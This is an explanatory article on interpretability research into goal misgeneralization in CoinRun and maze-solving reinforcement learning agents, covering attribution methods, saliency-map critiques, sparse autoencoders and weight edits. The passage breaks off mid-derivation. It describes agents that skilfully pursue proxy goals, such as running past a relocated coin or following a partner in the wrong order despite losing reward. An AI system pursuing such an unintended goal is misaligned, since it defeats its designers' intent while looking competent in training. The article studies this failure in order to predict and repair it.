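# Interpretability and the prediction of misgeneralization in game-playing reinforcement learning agents

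## The games, the agents and the kinds of prediction at issue

Interpretability is the study of which parts of a trained neural network respond to which features of the input, and how those parts affect the output. Researchers have applied it to small networks that play video games, partly because the results are easy to check, since anyone can see whether a character dodged a saw. They have studied two of these game-playing agents unusually closely. One plays CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. The other steers a mouse through a maze that contains a piece of cheese. Both agents learned their game well, but on new kinds of levels they competently headed for the wrong place. The question is whether anyone could have predicted this by examining the network's internals before watching it happen.

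### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning uses reward to train a program, called an agent. At each time step the agent receives an observation, which in these games is a small color image, and chooses an action, such as jumping or stepping left. The game then returns a new image and a reward, a number that is nearly always zero. One run through a level is called an episode. The agent learns a policy, a function that takes the current image and assigns a probability to each available action. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent receives more reward per episode.

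The usual methods fit a value function alongside the policy. It estimates future reward from the current image, counting a reward slightly less for each step of delay. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CoinRun, used a discount factor of 0.999 per step because a good agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. At that rate, a coin 50 steps away is worth about 95 percent of its full reward and a coin 500 steps away about 61 percent. A well-fitted value output therefore rises as the character gets further along the level, whether or not a coin is in view.

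Both agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO as these researchers used it is an actor-critic method: the policy is the actor and the value function the critic. The algorithm plays for a while under the current policy and computes an advantage for each action, roughly how much better things went than the critic's estimate. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. To keep one lucky batch of play from wrecking the policy, PPO tracks the ratio $r$ between an action's new probability and its old one, and for each action it maximizes

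$$\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is a small number, commonly 0.2. If a good action had probability 0.5, training gains nothing in that round by pushing it past 0.6.

After training, the critic plays no part in choosing actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), who trained the maze agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the actor and the critic on one shared network, a common arrangement. A feature inside that network can therefore raise or lower the value estimate and still have little effect on what the agent does. Anyone who tries to infer an agent's goals from its value function has to take this into account.

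The shared part is a convolutional network, which processes the image in layers. The image is 64 by 64 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative results into zero. The output is a new grid, called a channel, and each number in it is an activation. Different sets of weights produce different channels, and later layers apply the same process to the previous layer's channels. One channel may respond to vertical edges, and another, deeper in the network, to coins. A strong activation near the top left of a channel points to something near the top left of the image, so a researcher can read the channel as a rough map.

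The maze agent has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million parameters (the weights and similar adjustable numbers), according to *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 cells, or 32,768 activations. Each cell corresponds to a four-by-four-pixel patch of the image but also draws on the area around it. Some stages have residual connections, which add a stage's input to its output. The final layers combine information from across the image into action probabilities and a value estimate.

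After training, the parameters stay fixed while the activations change with every frame. Researchers can edit either one. A weight edit is a lasting change to the parameters, made by hand without retraining. An activation edit overwrites some of the activations while the network runs, without changing the parameters.

### CoinRun and the maze

In CoinRun the character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary saws, pacing enemies and chasms, any of which kills the character. The only reward is a fixed one for reaching the coin. The level ends when the character reaches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. Because the image stays centered on the character, the coin is out of view for much of the level. In the original game, two small squares in the upper left corner show the character's horizontal and vertical speed, which a network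 without memory could not work out from a single frame. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes a second version, which is part of a suite of 16 games called Procgen Benchmark. This version leaves out the speed squares, which makes the game much harder.

The maze game comes from the same suite. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner and can move in four directions or stay put. Reaching the cheese brings a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Mazes range from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25, and solid wall fills the rest of the board when the maze is small. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. The network receives the entire board as a 64 by 64 image, in which each square is two or three pixels across. The cheese is always in the image, so a mouse's failure to reach it can't be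 explained by the cheese being off screen, as a CoinRun agent's failure to reach the coin sometimes can.

### What random levels leave open

Both games use procedural generation, in which a program builds each level at random from rules, so the agent keeps meeting new levels. The designers wanted to stop agents from memorizing routes, and training on more levels greatly improves performance on new ones. In the CoinRun paper by Cobbe and colleagues, agents with the stronger of the two network designs compared solved 99.4 percent of their training levels but only 66.6 percent of new ones when they trained on 100 levels. When they trained on 16,000 levels, they solved 98.0 percent of those levels and 97.8 percent of new ones. The Procgen team also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, much as older Atari benchmarks do. The agents became competent over the first several levels of most games,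 but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing of general use.

This kind of randomness protects only against memorizing the features that the generator varies. The CoinRun agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels saw about two million different ones, all with the coin at the far right. "Collect the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" therefore earned exactly the same reward throughout training. Fresh test levels from the same generator also have the coin at the far right, so a test score of 98 percent is consistent with either goal.

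A proxy goal is an unintended goal that earns full reward in training, such as reaching the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because the agent achieves them more often along the way. This expected tendency does not settle which goal a particular agent has learned. To tell that from the agent's play, somebody has to build an off-distribution level, of a kind that never appeared in training, in which the two goals lead to different places.

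### Competent failure

Some agents get stuck or die on such levels. Others keep their skill but use it to pursue a goal other than the one their reward was meant to teach, which is called goal misgeneralization. In the standard example, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random points in the level, and their agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both sorts of failure in a single agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world, and during training an expert partner led the way. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is plain incompetence. When they swapped the expert for a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed this partner around every obstacle. It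 accumulated negative reward and scored worse than if it had stood still, even though its observations included that reward.

The definitions differ slightly. Shah and colleagues require that the agent could still achieve the intended goal in the new setting but that its behavior fits some other goal instead. They provisionally take "could" to mean that a little further tuning would be enough. Langosco and colleagues require low reward and goal-directed behavior, which they define by comparing two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One, with probability $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$, is that the path came from a policy pursuing some reward. The other, with probability $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$, is that it came from a fixed rule for reacting to observations, with no goal behind it. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if test reward is low and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$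 on average. On constructed paths in a small grid world, the method gave a probability of goal-directedness above 0.999 to paths that led to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to paths on which the agent moved at random until it reached a memorized route. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun and the maze, they judge goal-directedness by watching what the agent does.

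CoinRun rewards the agent only for reaching the coin, so the objective is correct and a badly chosen reward is not to blame for these failures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper that uses the coin as its example, reserves the term "goal misspecification" for cases in which the training objective itself fails to capture what people want. More skill does not necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent that plans with a biased idea of reward gets better at reaching the wrong goal as its model of the world improves.

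These definitions concern only behavior, which is their most awkward feature for interpretability. Shah and colleagues explicitly state that theirs does not require an internal representation of a goal. An agent might run to the right on every level without containing anything that a researcher could identify as the goal of running right. Researchers have to determine by experiment whether a given network contains such a representation.

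### Explanations, edit predictions and forecasts

Mini and colleagues argue for studying an agent's internals because its behavior can mislead. In their view, an agent with the wrong goal may look faultless until its situation changes, and a researcher who understood its goals could better predict what it will do then. Others in the field share this hope, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has a section on predicting behavior in novel situations. How far the work on game agents supports that hope depends on what the researchers claimed, and they made three kinds of claims.

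An explanation accounts for a failure that somebody has already seen. Suppose a CoinRun agent jumps into a saw, and a researcher finds that a channel that normally responds to saws was inactive just before the jump. This explanation may well be true, and may be useful, but a researcher who already knows the outcome and has thousands of activations to search can usually find some plausible explanation.

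An edit prediction is a claim about what a network will do after a researcher alters it. If a channel encodes the positions of saws, then removing its influence should cause more deaths by saw and leave the rest of the agent's play unchanged. This is a stricter test than explanation, because the edited agent may not behave as predicted. But a successful prediction establishes only what the channel does. An agent's network could contain an accurate coin detector and respond to edits of that detector exactly as predicted, and the agent could still run past a misplaced coin because other parts of the network outweigh the detector.

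A forecast is a claim about what the unedited network will do on off-distribution levels. Only a forecast anticipates misgeneralization. "This agent will ignore a coin in the middle of the level" is a forecast if its author commits to it before anyone has tried such a level. Explanations and edit predictions can provide evidence for a forecast, but so can information unrelated to the network's internals. For example, someone who knew only that the coin was always at the far right during training could have guessed that the agent might learn to go there. Forecasts that use internal evidence ought to be better than that guess.

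For any result, then, it matters when the researchers made their claim. Alexander Turner, who led the maze study and writes online as TurnTrout, had the team record predictions during the work to guard against hindsight, and invited readers to commit to their own before seeing the results. One question was how likely it was that the team could steer the mouse to a range of places by editing at most 0.01 percent of activations. Turner also promised to publish whatever the team found, arguing that readers mostly hear about methods that worked. This is good practice, but it came too late to test whether anyone could foresee the failure itself. Turner's team picked this network because it was already known to misgeneralize, so only the details and the effects of edits were left to predict.

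It also matters whether a quick behavioral test, which runs the agent on chosen levels and records what it does without looking inside the network, would have found the same thing. Procgen games run at thousands of steps per second on one processor core, according to Cobbe and colleagues, so a thousand CoinRun levels at the maximum length of 1,000 steps take minutes to simulate, plus the time the network needs to choose its actions. By comparison, Langosco and colleagues report about 30 hours on a graphics processor for each training run. When testing is this fast, the one clear use for internal inspection is helping to choose the levels. A test can't reveal anything until somebody thinks of moving the coin, and evidence from inside the network might suggest which levels are worth building.

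The last question is whether the finding led to a repair, meaning an agent that pursues the intended goal on the new levels. Blinding an agent to saws or luring a mouse to a chosen square does not count. Changing the training levels sometimes produces a repair, and it requires no knowledge of the network's internals. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent trained on 25-step episodes kept gathering shields against monsters after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer of the apples that earned its reward. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, did not do this.

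## How attribution and example images reveal what a CoinRun agent detects

To predict an agent's behavior from its internals, researchers first need to know what the network detects. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied this in CoinRun by combining attribution, which divides a network output among the activations that contributed to it, with feature visualization, which shows the images or image patches that most strongly activate part of a network. This let them mark which objects in a game frame raised the network's estimate of success and which lowered it. Later studies of game agents have reused both their tools and their network design.

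### A network simplified for inspection

Hilton and colleagues trained their agent with PPO for about 2 billion time steps on the original version of CoinRun, which has the speed squares in the corner. The network has five convolutional layers followed by three dense layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The first convolutional layer has 16 channels and the other four have 32 each. A pooling step follows every convolutional layer except the second, merging each two-by-two block of activations into one number and halving each channel's height and width. The last dense layer has ten outputs, one for the value estimate and one for each of nine actions.

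They started from a design with 12 convolutional layers from an earlier system called IMPALA, and changed it in ways they hoped would aid interpretation without noticeably hurting the agent's play. They removed the residual connections so that all information has to pass through every layer. They also replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in a block of four, with a smoother rule based on the squares of all four. Their attribution method relies on gradients, and under max pooling the gradient jumps whenever a different activation becomes the largest.

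Cutting the convolutional layers from 12 to five seemed to be the most important change. In the shorter network, the channels that detect objects were concentrated in the third convolutional layer, named 2b. With more layers, they were scattered among channels that were harder to interpret. Each cell of layer 2b draws on a 24-by-24-pixel patch, more than a third of the image's width, which can include an object and some of its surroundings. Hilton and colleagues had much more trouble finding interpretable features in the other layers, and their main analysis uses layer 2b. An ordinary agent, such as the much deeper maze agent, may be harder to interpret.

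### Dividing the value estimate among activations

Because CoinRun rewards only reaching the coin, the value estimate amounts to the probability of finishing the level, discounted for delay. Let $A(x)$ be the activations of layer 2b for an image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, from layer 2b to the value output. The value estimate is $V(x) = F(A(x))$, and attribution divides it among the activations in $A(x)$.

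The simplest method multiplies each activation by its gradient, the rate at which the value estimate changes as that activation increases. But the gradient gives the slope only at the activation's current level, and the slope may have been quite different lower down. Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient over the whole climb. Hilton and colleagues scale all the activations in the layer together, from zero up to their actual levels, and compute

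$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla_a F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha\right)\odot A(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the scaling factor and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In practice they approximate the integral from ten points, $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 1$. The result is one number for each channel at each position.

Apart from that approximation, these numbers add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, where $F(0)$ is the value estimate with every activation in the layer set to zero. As $\alpha$ increases, $F(\alpha A(x))$ changes at a rate equal to the sum of each activation times its gradient. Integrating that rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives $F(A(x)) - F(0)$, which equals $V(x) - F(0)$. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

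A function of two activations shows how gradient times activation differs from integrated gradients. Let $F(a) = \max(0,\ a_1 + a_2 - 1)$, which is 0 unless the activations sum to more than 1. At $a = (1,1)$, the output and both gradients equal 1, so gradient times activation gives each activation a credit of 1, for a total of twice the output. Integrated gradients instead averages each gradient along the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Both gradients are 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, so they average 0.5. Each activation therefore gets a credit of 0.5, and the credits sum to the output, as they should.

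The simple method can also give an input too little credit. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the simple method gives the input no credit, although it is responsible for the entire rise. Integrated gradients credits the input with the full rise of 1.

Completeness determines the total credit but not how it is divided among the activations. Suppose that in the two-activation example the path first raised $a_1$ to 1 and then raised $a_2$. The output would stay at zero during the first step and rise to 1 during the second, so $a_2$ would get all the credit. Such paths satisfy completeness but may violate symmetry, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes, meaning that two activations with identical roles may receive different credit.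 Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always treats such activations equally.

Some choices in attribution are still a matter of taste. If $F$ returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first. A rival method, which averages over the possible orders of switching the inputs on, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. An attribution is therefore a sensible convention for sharing credit, but it does not directly measure what would happen if an object vanished from the screen.

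Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the whole output. In the CoinRun network, the baseline output $F(0)$ is about as large as a typical value estimate. The attributions therefore roughly account for how much better or worse the agent's prospects look than usual, and Hilton and colleagues describe positive attribution as good news and negative attribution as bad news.

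### Reducing 32 channels to a few kinds of object

This produces thousands of attributions for every frame, too many to inspect one by one. Hilton and colleagues condensed them with non-negative matrix factorization. They sampled a few thousand frames at wide intervals from the agent's play and computed the value attributions for each. They then arranged these in a table $M$ with one row for every position in every frame and one column for each of the 32 channels. The factorization looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product is close to the original:

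$$M \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\ H \ge 0$$

Each row of $H$ is a list of 32 channel weights, called a direction, and $W$ records how strongly each direction is present at each position. Because no entry is negative, directions can add together but never cancel, which tends to make each one correspond to a recognizable part of the scene.

Attributions can be negative, but the method accepts only non-negative numbers, so Hilton and colleagues split the positive and negative parts into separate rows. For example, a position with an attribution of 0.03 for one channel and −0.02 for another becomes two rows, one containing 0.03 and 0, the other 0 and 0.02. Each channel still has a single column for both its positive and negative contributions.

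The directions were nearly one-hot, meaning that each put almost all its weight on one channel. In effect, the factorization picks out the channels that matter most to the value estimate. This later made it simple to blind the agent to an object by editing its weights, because removing a direction was almost the same as disconnecting one channel.

When Hilton and colleagues reduced the 32 channels to four directions, they labeled them as follows:

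- buzzsaw obstacles
- coins
- enemies moving left
- the agent itself, or enemies moving right

They had also tried factorizing the activations instead of the attributions. That gave meaningful directions too, but many of the 16 they displayed responded to scenery, such as steps, the ends of platforms, and the edges of boxes and the screen. A channel may respond strongly to the end of a platform without affecting the output much, whereas factorizing attributions favors channels whose responses do affect it.

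However, these attributions measure each channel's effect on the value estimate, and the policy may make little use of the same channels. A channel that matters only to the policy might not appear among the directions. The list of four objects therefore doesn't show what the policy relies on, but researchers can check this by applying integrated gradients to the score of a single action, since the method works for any output.

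### Naming a direction from example images

The weights that make up a direction don't by themselves show what it detects. To find out, Hilton and colleagues searched the sampled frames for the positions where each direction was most active and displayed the image patches around those positions side by side. They limited how many examples could come from any one position to keep the display varied. Then they labeled each direction by hand. The label is easy to choose when every patch shows a round saw blade, but they gave one of the 16 activation directions the tentative label "Left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?"

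This method discards the position of each patch, which carries information in CoinRun. The character and the speed squares never move within the image, so one channel can have unrelated functions at different positions. Hilton and colleagues therefore built a second, spatially aware display. For each position, they found the frame that most activated the direction there, and they arranged the resulting patches in a grid laid out like the game screen.

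The grid for the coin direction shows that it responds to coins, but in the top left corner it also responds when the horizontal speed square is white, which means that the character is moving right at full speed. The left half of the grid is mostly blank because coins never appear in the left half of the agent's observations. The example images therefore contain no evidence about how the network responds to a coin there, and a researcher who reads the label "coin" can easily assume that the detector works everywhere.

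Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo*, had already used image patches similarly to study agents that play Atari games. In the submarine game Seaquest, they watched animations of a network's activations during play and noticed one unit that seemed to respond to submarines. They then used a tool to display the patches that activated this unit most strongly, and these supported the guess.

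### Why synthetic images failed

Researchers who study image classifiers often use a different kind of feature visualization, which requires no example images. They start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase a chosen activation. On a network trained to classify photographs, this can produce recognizable textures and parts of objects. When Hilton and colleagues tried it on the CoinRun network, they got only featureless clouds of color, except in the first layer. Earlier work by Such and colleagues on Atari agents had mixed results.

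Hilton and colleagues tried several ways to improve the pictures, but none helped noticeably. They shifted the image randomly between steps, by larger and smaller amounts, to rule out patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. They penalized extreme colors, which only shrank the most garish regions. They tried other targets, including the directions from the factorization and the full set of activations that a real frame produces. They also retrained the agent on a version of CoinRun with randomly generated artwork, and on images with added noise.

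They attribute this to CoinRun not demanding much visual skill. An agent can tell a coin from a saw by a few characteristic pixels, and such shortcuts work well on the narrow range of images the game produces. Optimization from noise searches among all possible images, where the same shortcuts give unpredictable results. Evidence from mazes fits this account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that agents trained to reach a yellow line detect it mainly by its red or its green values, and that which of the two they use is arbitrary.

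If the explanation is right, it also matters for predicting the agent's behavior. A detector made of pixel shortcuts may stop working, or respond to the wrong thing, on levels that look different from the training levels. Example images from training would not reveal this, because they all come from levels where the shortcut works.

### Mislabeled features and strange attributions

Example images show only the strongest responses, so they can misrepresent what a channel usually does. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1.0 at any platform and gains another 0.2 when there is a buzzsaw on it. The top examples will all contain buzzsaws, although the channel mainly detects platforms. Hilton described a real case in a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021). All the examples for the direction labeled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contained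 buzzsaws, but during play the direction was often active on platforms without any. The remedy is to look at weaker responses too, and to watch the channel over whole episodes, which Hilton and colleagues' published interface allows.

The attributions are very sparse. In one frame that Hilton and colleagues examined, the top ten combinations of channel and position accounted for more than 80 percent of the total. They smoothed the attributions over neighboring positions to make them visible, which made them somewhat less precise. In the same frame, the buzzsaw channel had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it, although a buzzsaw should only be bad for the agent. Their best guess is that when objects or pixels regularly appear together, the attribution can be divided among them in many ways with nearly the same total.

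Unusual frames are even harder to interpret. When an odd event pushed the network to an extreme output, most of the directions received large positive and large negative attributions at once. Much of the attribution also fell outside the chosen directions, perhaps because the factorization weights every frame equally, so rare frames have little influence on it. Hilton and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the erratic signs. The difficulty of interpreting unusual frames is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to predict misgeneralization, since off-distribution levels are likely to produce such frames.

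### Why a saliency map needs an experiment

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the input image to show which regions most affect an output. Researchers had used such maps on game agents for years before the CoinRun study. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 11 papers that did so and collected 46 claims about what the agents were doing. Forty of these claims used the map to explain the agent's behavior, and only three came with any further experiment.

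Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations of this kind by changing the state of the game and checking whether the map changed as the explanation implied. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, a map often lights up around a gap in the wall of bricks. A popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at such tunnels. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves sideways. But the region faded when they moved the bricks left and brightened when they moved them right. The response depended heavily on location, which a general habit of aiming at tunnels does not explain.

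In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues replaced the displayed score with a constant, a countdown or random numbers. The maps stayed much the same, but the agent's rewards fell by different amounts, and changes in the map correlated only weakly with changes in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27). Nearly identical maps can therefore accompany quite different behavior. In a third test, enemies looked brighter to a person watching the maps when they were close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no meaningful relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

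Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but poor for confirming them. The CoinRun attributions are more informative than a pixel map because they also identify the responsible channel, but the same caution applies. The claim that the network detects coins and that coins raise its value estimate is a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing the network or the game. Hilton and colleagues changed the network, but finding out whether the agent pursues coins requires moving the coin.

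Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, tested saliency maps differently, by checking whether the highlighted parts of an image are enough to make the agent choose its original action. A widely used method that blurs one region at a time succeeded only 16.9 percent of the time in Super Mario Bros. but 92.7 percent in a driving simulator, so a method's results in one game are a poor guide to its reliability in another. Their own method, which trains a second network to draw the maps, scored 95.9 percent in Mario and 98.1 percent in the simulator. It is much better at finding pixels that are enough to produce an action, but a person still has to decide what those pixels mean to the agent, and the Breakout explanation went wrong at that step.

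Recent heat maps of CoinRun have added little. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared five kinds of agent and reported that one trained with a curiosity bonus came to focus on platform edges and collectible objects. But the agents trained on only ten levels for 1 million steps, a two-thousandth of the training that Hilton and colleagues used. Pandev also did not test the maps by altering the game.

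### Sparse autoencoders

The main new tool since 2020 is the sparse autoencoder, which researchers developed largely for language models. A network may represent more things than it has units, so each thing is spread over several units and each unit helps represent several things. Sparse autoencoders address this problem, which factorization into a few channels does not. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the first network's activations through a much larger hidden layer, in which only a few units may be active at a time. Ideally, each hidden unit, or feature, then represents one thing. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies the same reasoning to networks that control robots.

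Sparse autoencoders have had modest results on game agents so far. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained one on the final 512 activations of a small network that plays Ms. Pac-Man. About 80 percent of its 2,048 features never became active in 1,000 test games, but some of the others were easy to understand. One was active in about 1 percent of frames, when the character was moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it pushed the network toward continuing left or turning up rather than turning back.

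Ms. Pac-Man has fixed mazes, so it is hard to tell whether a feature like this represents a general situation or a memorized place. *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2024) raises a similar objection to earlier studies of Atari agents, which grouped frames by the agents' internal activations. In fixed scenes, frames with the same meaning also tend to look alike, so the paper uses Procgen games to separate meaning from appearance.

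A sparse autoencoder trained only to reproduce activations may also learn features that make no difference to the agent's choices. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies agents in a rule-based sorting game, adds a second training goal, that a linear readout of the features should predict the agent's action scores. Hilton and colleagues factorized attributions instead of activations for a similar reason, but their features had to be relevant to the value estimate rather than the policy.

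The closest comparison with the CoinRun network comes from Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects colored keys to open locks on the way to a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent with a five-convolution network modeled on the one by Hilton and colleagues. The same channels responded to all three keys and to the gem, at a different level for each. The author suspected that each channel was mixing several features and trained sparse autoencoders on two of the layers, with four times as many features as channels. Substituting the reconstructed activations preserved almost all of the agent's performance, so the autoencoders had captured what the network needed. But their features also responded to several objects at different levels, with no separate feature for each key. In a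 network like this, a label such as "blue key" would describe a channel only at a certain level of activation, and image patches chosen for the strongest responses could miss the other objects.

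## Explaining CoinRun failures and blinding the agent to chosen hazards

Hilton and colleagues used their labeled channels to work out why the agent sometimes died. They estimated that the fully trained agent fails about one level in 200, though in their count over 10,000 levels it failed 73, or one in 137. They stepped through a few failures frame by frame, with the attributions overlaid on the image, and could usually tell what had gone wrong.

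### Three failed levels

They published three of these cases, which they describe as cherry-picked. In one, the character was in mid-air with a buzzsaw ahead when an enemy moved in front of the saw and hid it. The agent steered too far to the right, and by the time the saw came back into view, the character could no longer avoid it.

Another failure came from an oddity of the controls. After the agent presses up, the character doesn't jump until the agent takes an action other than up. Pressing down immediately after up cancels the jump, but down also makes the character step off a box. The agent pressed down, apparently to delay a jump, and the character dropped from its box onto an enemy. In the remaining case, the character was jumping towards a platform when the platform went below the bottom edge of the image. The agent then didn't move far enough right to land on it.

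The failures involving the covered saw and the lost platform have the same cause. The network has no memory, so it chooses each action from a single image, and anything missing from that image has no influence on the choice. Anyone who knew this design could have guessed that objects passing out of sight would cause trouble. The attributions can help check the particular case by showing whether the response to the saw disappeared when the enemy covered it.

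Hilton and colleagues say that bad luck also often contributed to failures, because the agent draws each action at random from the policy's probabilities. If a fatal action has a probability of only 1 in 1,000 at each step, the agent will take it in almost a fifth of levels that last 200 steps. Replaying a level can help separate bad luck from bad perception. Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun so that a seed number completely determines each level, so a researcher can rebuild the one where the agent died and run the agent through it a thousand times. Deaths in 400 of those runs would suggest that the agent regularly gets something wrong, while deaths in only two would suggest bad luck.

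All three accounts explain failures that had already happened. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such accounts as claims that an experiment could refute, in the form that a certain object matters to the network, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behavior. The covered-saw explanation is easy to test. If it is right, the agent should die more often on levels where enemies pace back and forth in front of saws, and a researcher who wrote that down before building the levels would have made a forecast.

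### Frames where the value estimate jumped

Deaths are easy to find, but a network can also make errors that do no visible harm. To find those, Hilton and colleagues reused a quantity from training. PPO needs an advantage for every action, and the usual way to compute it is generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, built from one-step surprises. The surprise at step $t$ is

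$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $V(s_t)$ the value estimate for the current state. It is positive when the next moment looks better than the current estimate implied. The advantage adds up the surprises from that step onward, with less weight on later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

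Setting $\lambda = 0$ keeps only the immediate surprise, while $\lambda = 1$ gives the discounted reward that followed, minus the original estimate. Hilton and colleagues kept their training settings of $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, under which a surprise 13 steps later counts about half as much as an immediate one.

Suppose the value estimates are consistent, so that every surprise is zero, except in one frame where the estimate is too high by $h$. The step into that frame has a surprise of $\gamma h$, and the step out of it has a surprise of $-h$, so the action taken in that frame has an advantage of $-h$. The action before it has an advantage of $\gamma h - \gamma\lambda h = \gamma h(1-\lambda)$, which is only about a twentieth of $h$ because the two surprises almost cancel. A one-frame overestimate therefore appears as an unusually low advantage in that frame, and a one-frame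 underestimate as an unusually high one.

An extreme advantage can also mean that something unexpected really happened. If a character dies when the value estimate is 95 percent, the advantage is −0.95, far larger in magnitude than most errors of perception produce, so a person still has to look at each flagged frame. Flagging the frames requires only the rewards and the value output. The researcher uses the hidden layers afterwards to try to explain the jump.

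Hilton and colleagues found two jumps in the value estimate that they call hallucinations, in which the network responded to an object that wasn't there. In one, the estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single time step because the coin detector responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall. In the other, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent for a single step because the buzzsaw detector responded to the gray-blue character crouching against a mottled background. By the calculation above, these errors would give advantages of roughly −0.03 and +0.09.

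The evidence for the false saw is weaker than the evidence for the false coin. A real buzzsaw was in the same frame, and Hilton and colleagues blame the character because more of the negative attribution fell on it than on the buzzsaw. But this was one of the unusual frames where the attributions had erratic signs. Atrey and colleagues criticize a published claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, because it is unclear what observation could prove the claim wrong. The hallucinations are easier to check than that claim. Someone could repaint the mottled background, feed the altered frame to the network, and see whether the estimate returns to about 94 percent.

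Neither hallucination changed the agent's actions, since both lasted only one frame. But the policy uses the same convolutional layers as the value estimate, so a hallucinated saw that lasted several frames might well make the agent jump when no obstacle is there. Building levels with more of the backgrounds that set off the detectors could test this.

### Removing a direction from the weights

Hilton and colleagues had so far used the labels only for explanation. To test them, they edited the network, intending to make the agent stop responding to one kind of hazard but otherwise play as before.

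Let $v$ be the buzzsaw direction, with its 32 channel weights. At any position in the image, the layer's 32 activations form a vector $a$. The part of $a$ that lies along $v$ is $\frac{v \cdot a}{|v|^2}\,v$. Subtracting it is the same as multiplying $a$ by the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{|v|^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This matrix turns $v$ itself into zero and leaves any vector at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

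A researcher could do this subtraction as an activation edit, the kind of change that Mini and colleagues later made to the maze agent. Hilton and colleagues instead built it into the weights of the next convolutional layer. That layer looks at a window of five by five positions, and for each position in the window it has a 32-by-32 matrix $K$ that converts incoming activations into outgoing ones by computing $K^{\mathsf T}a$. They replaced every $K$ with $PK$. Because $P$ is symmetric,

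$$(PK)^{\mathsf T}a = K^{\mathsf T}(Pa)$$

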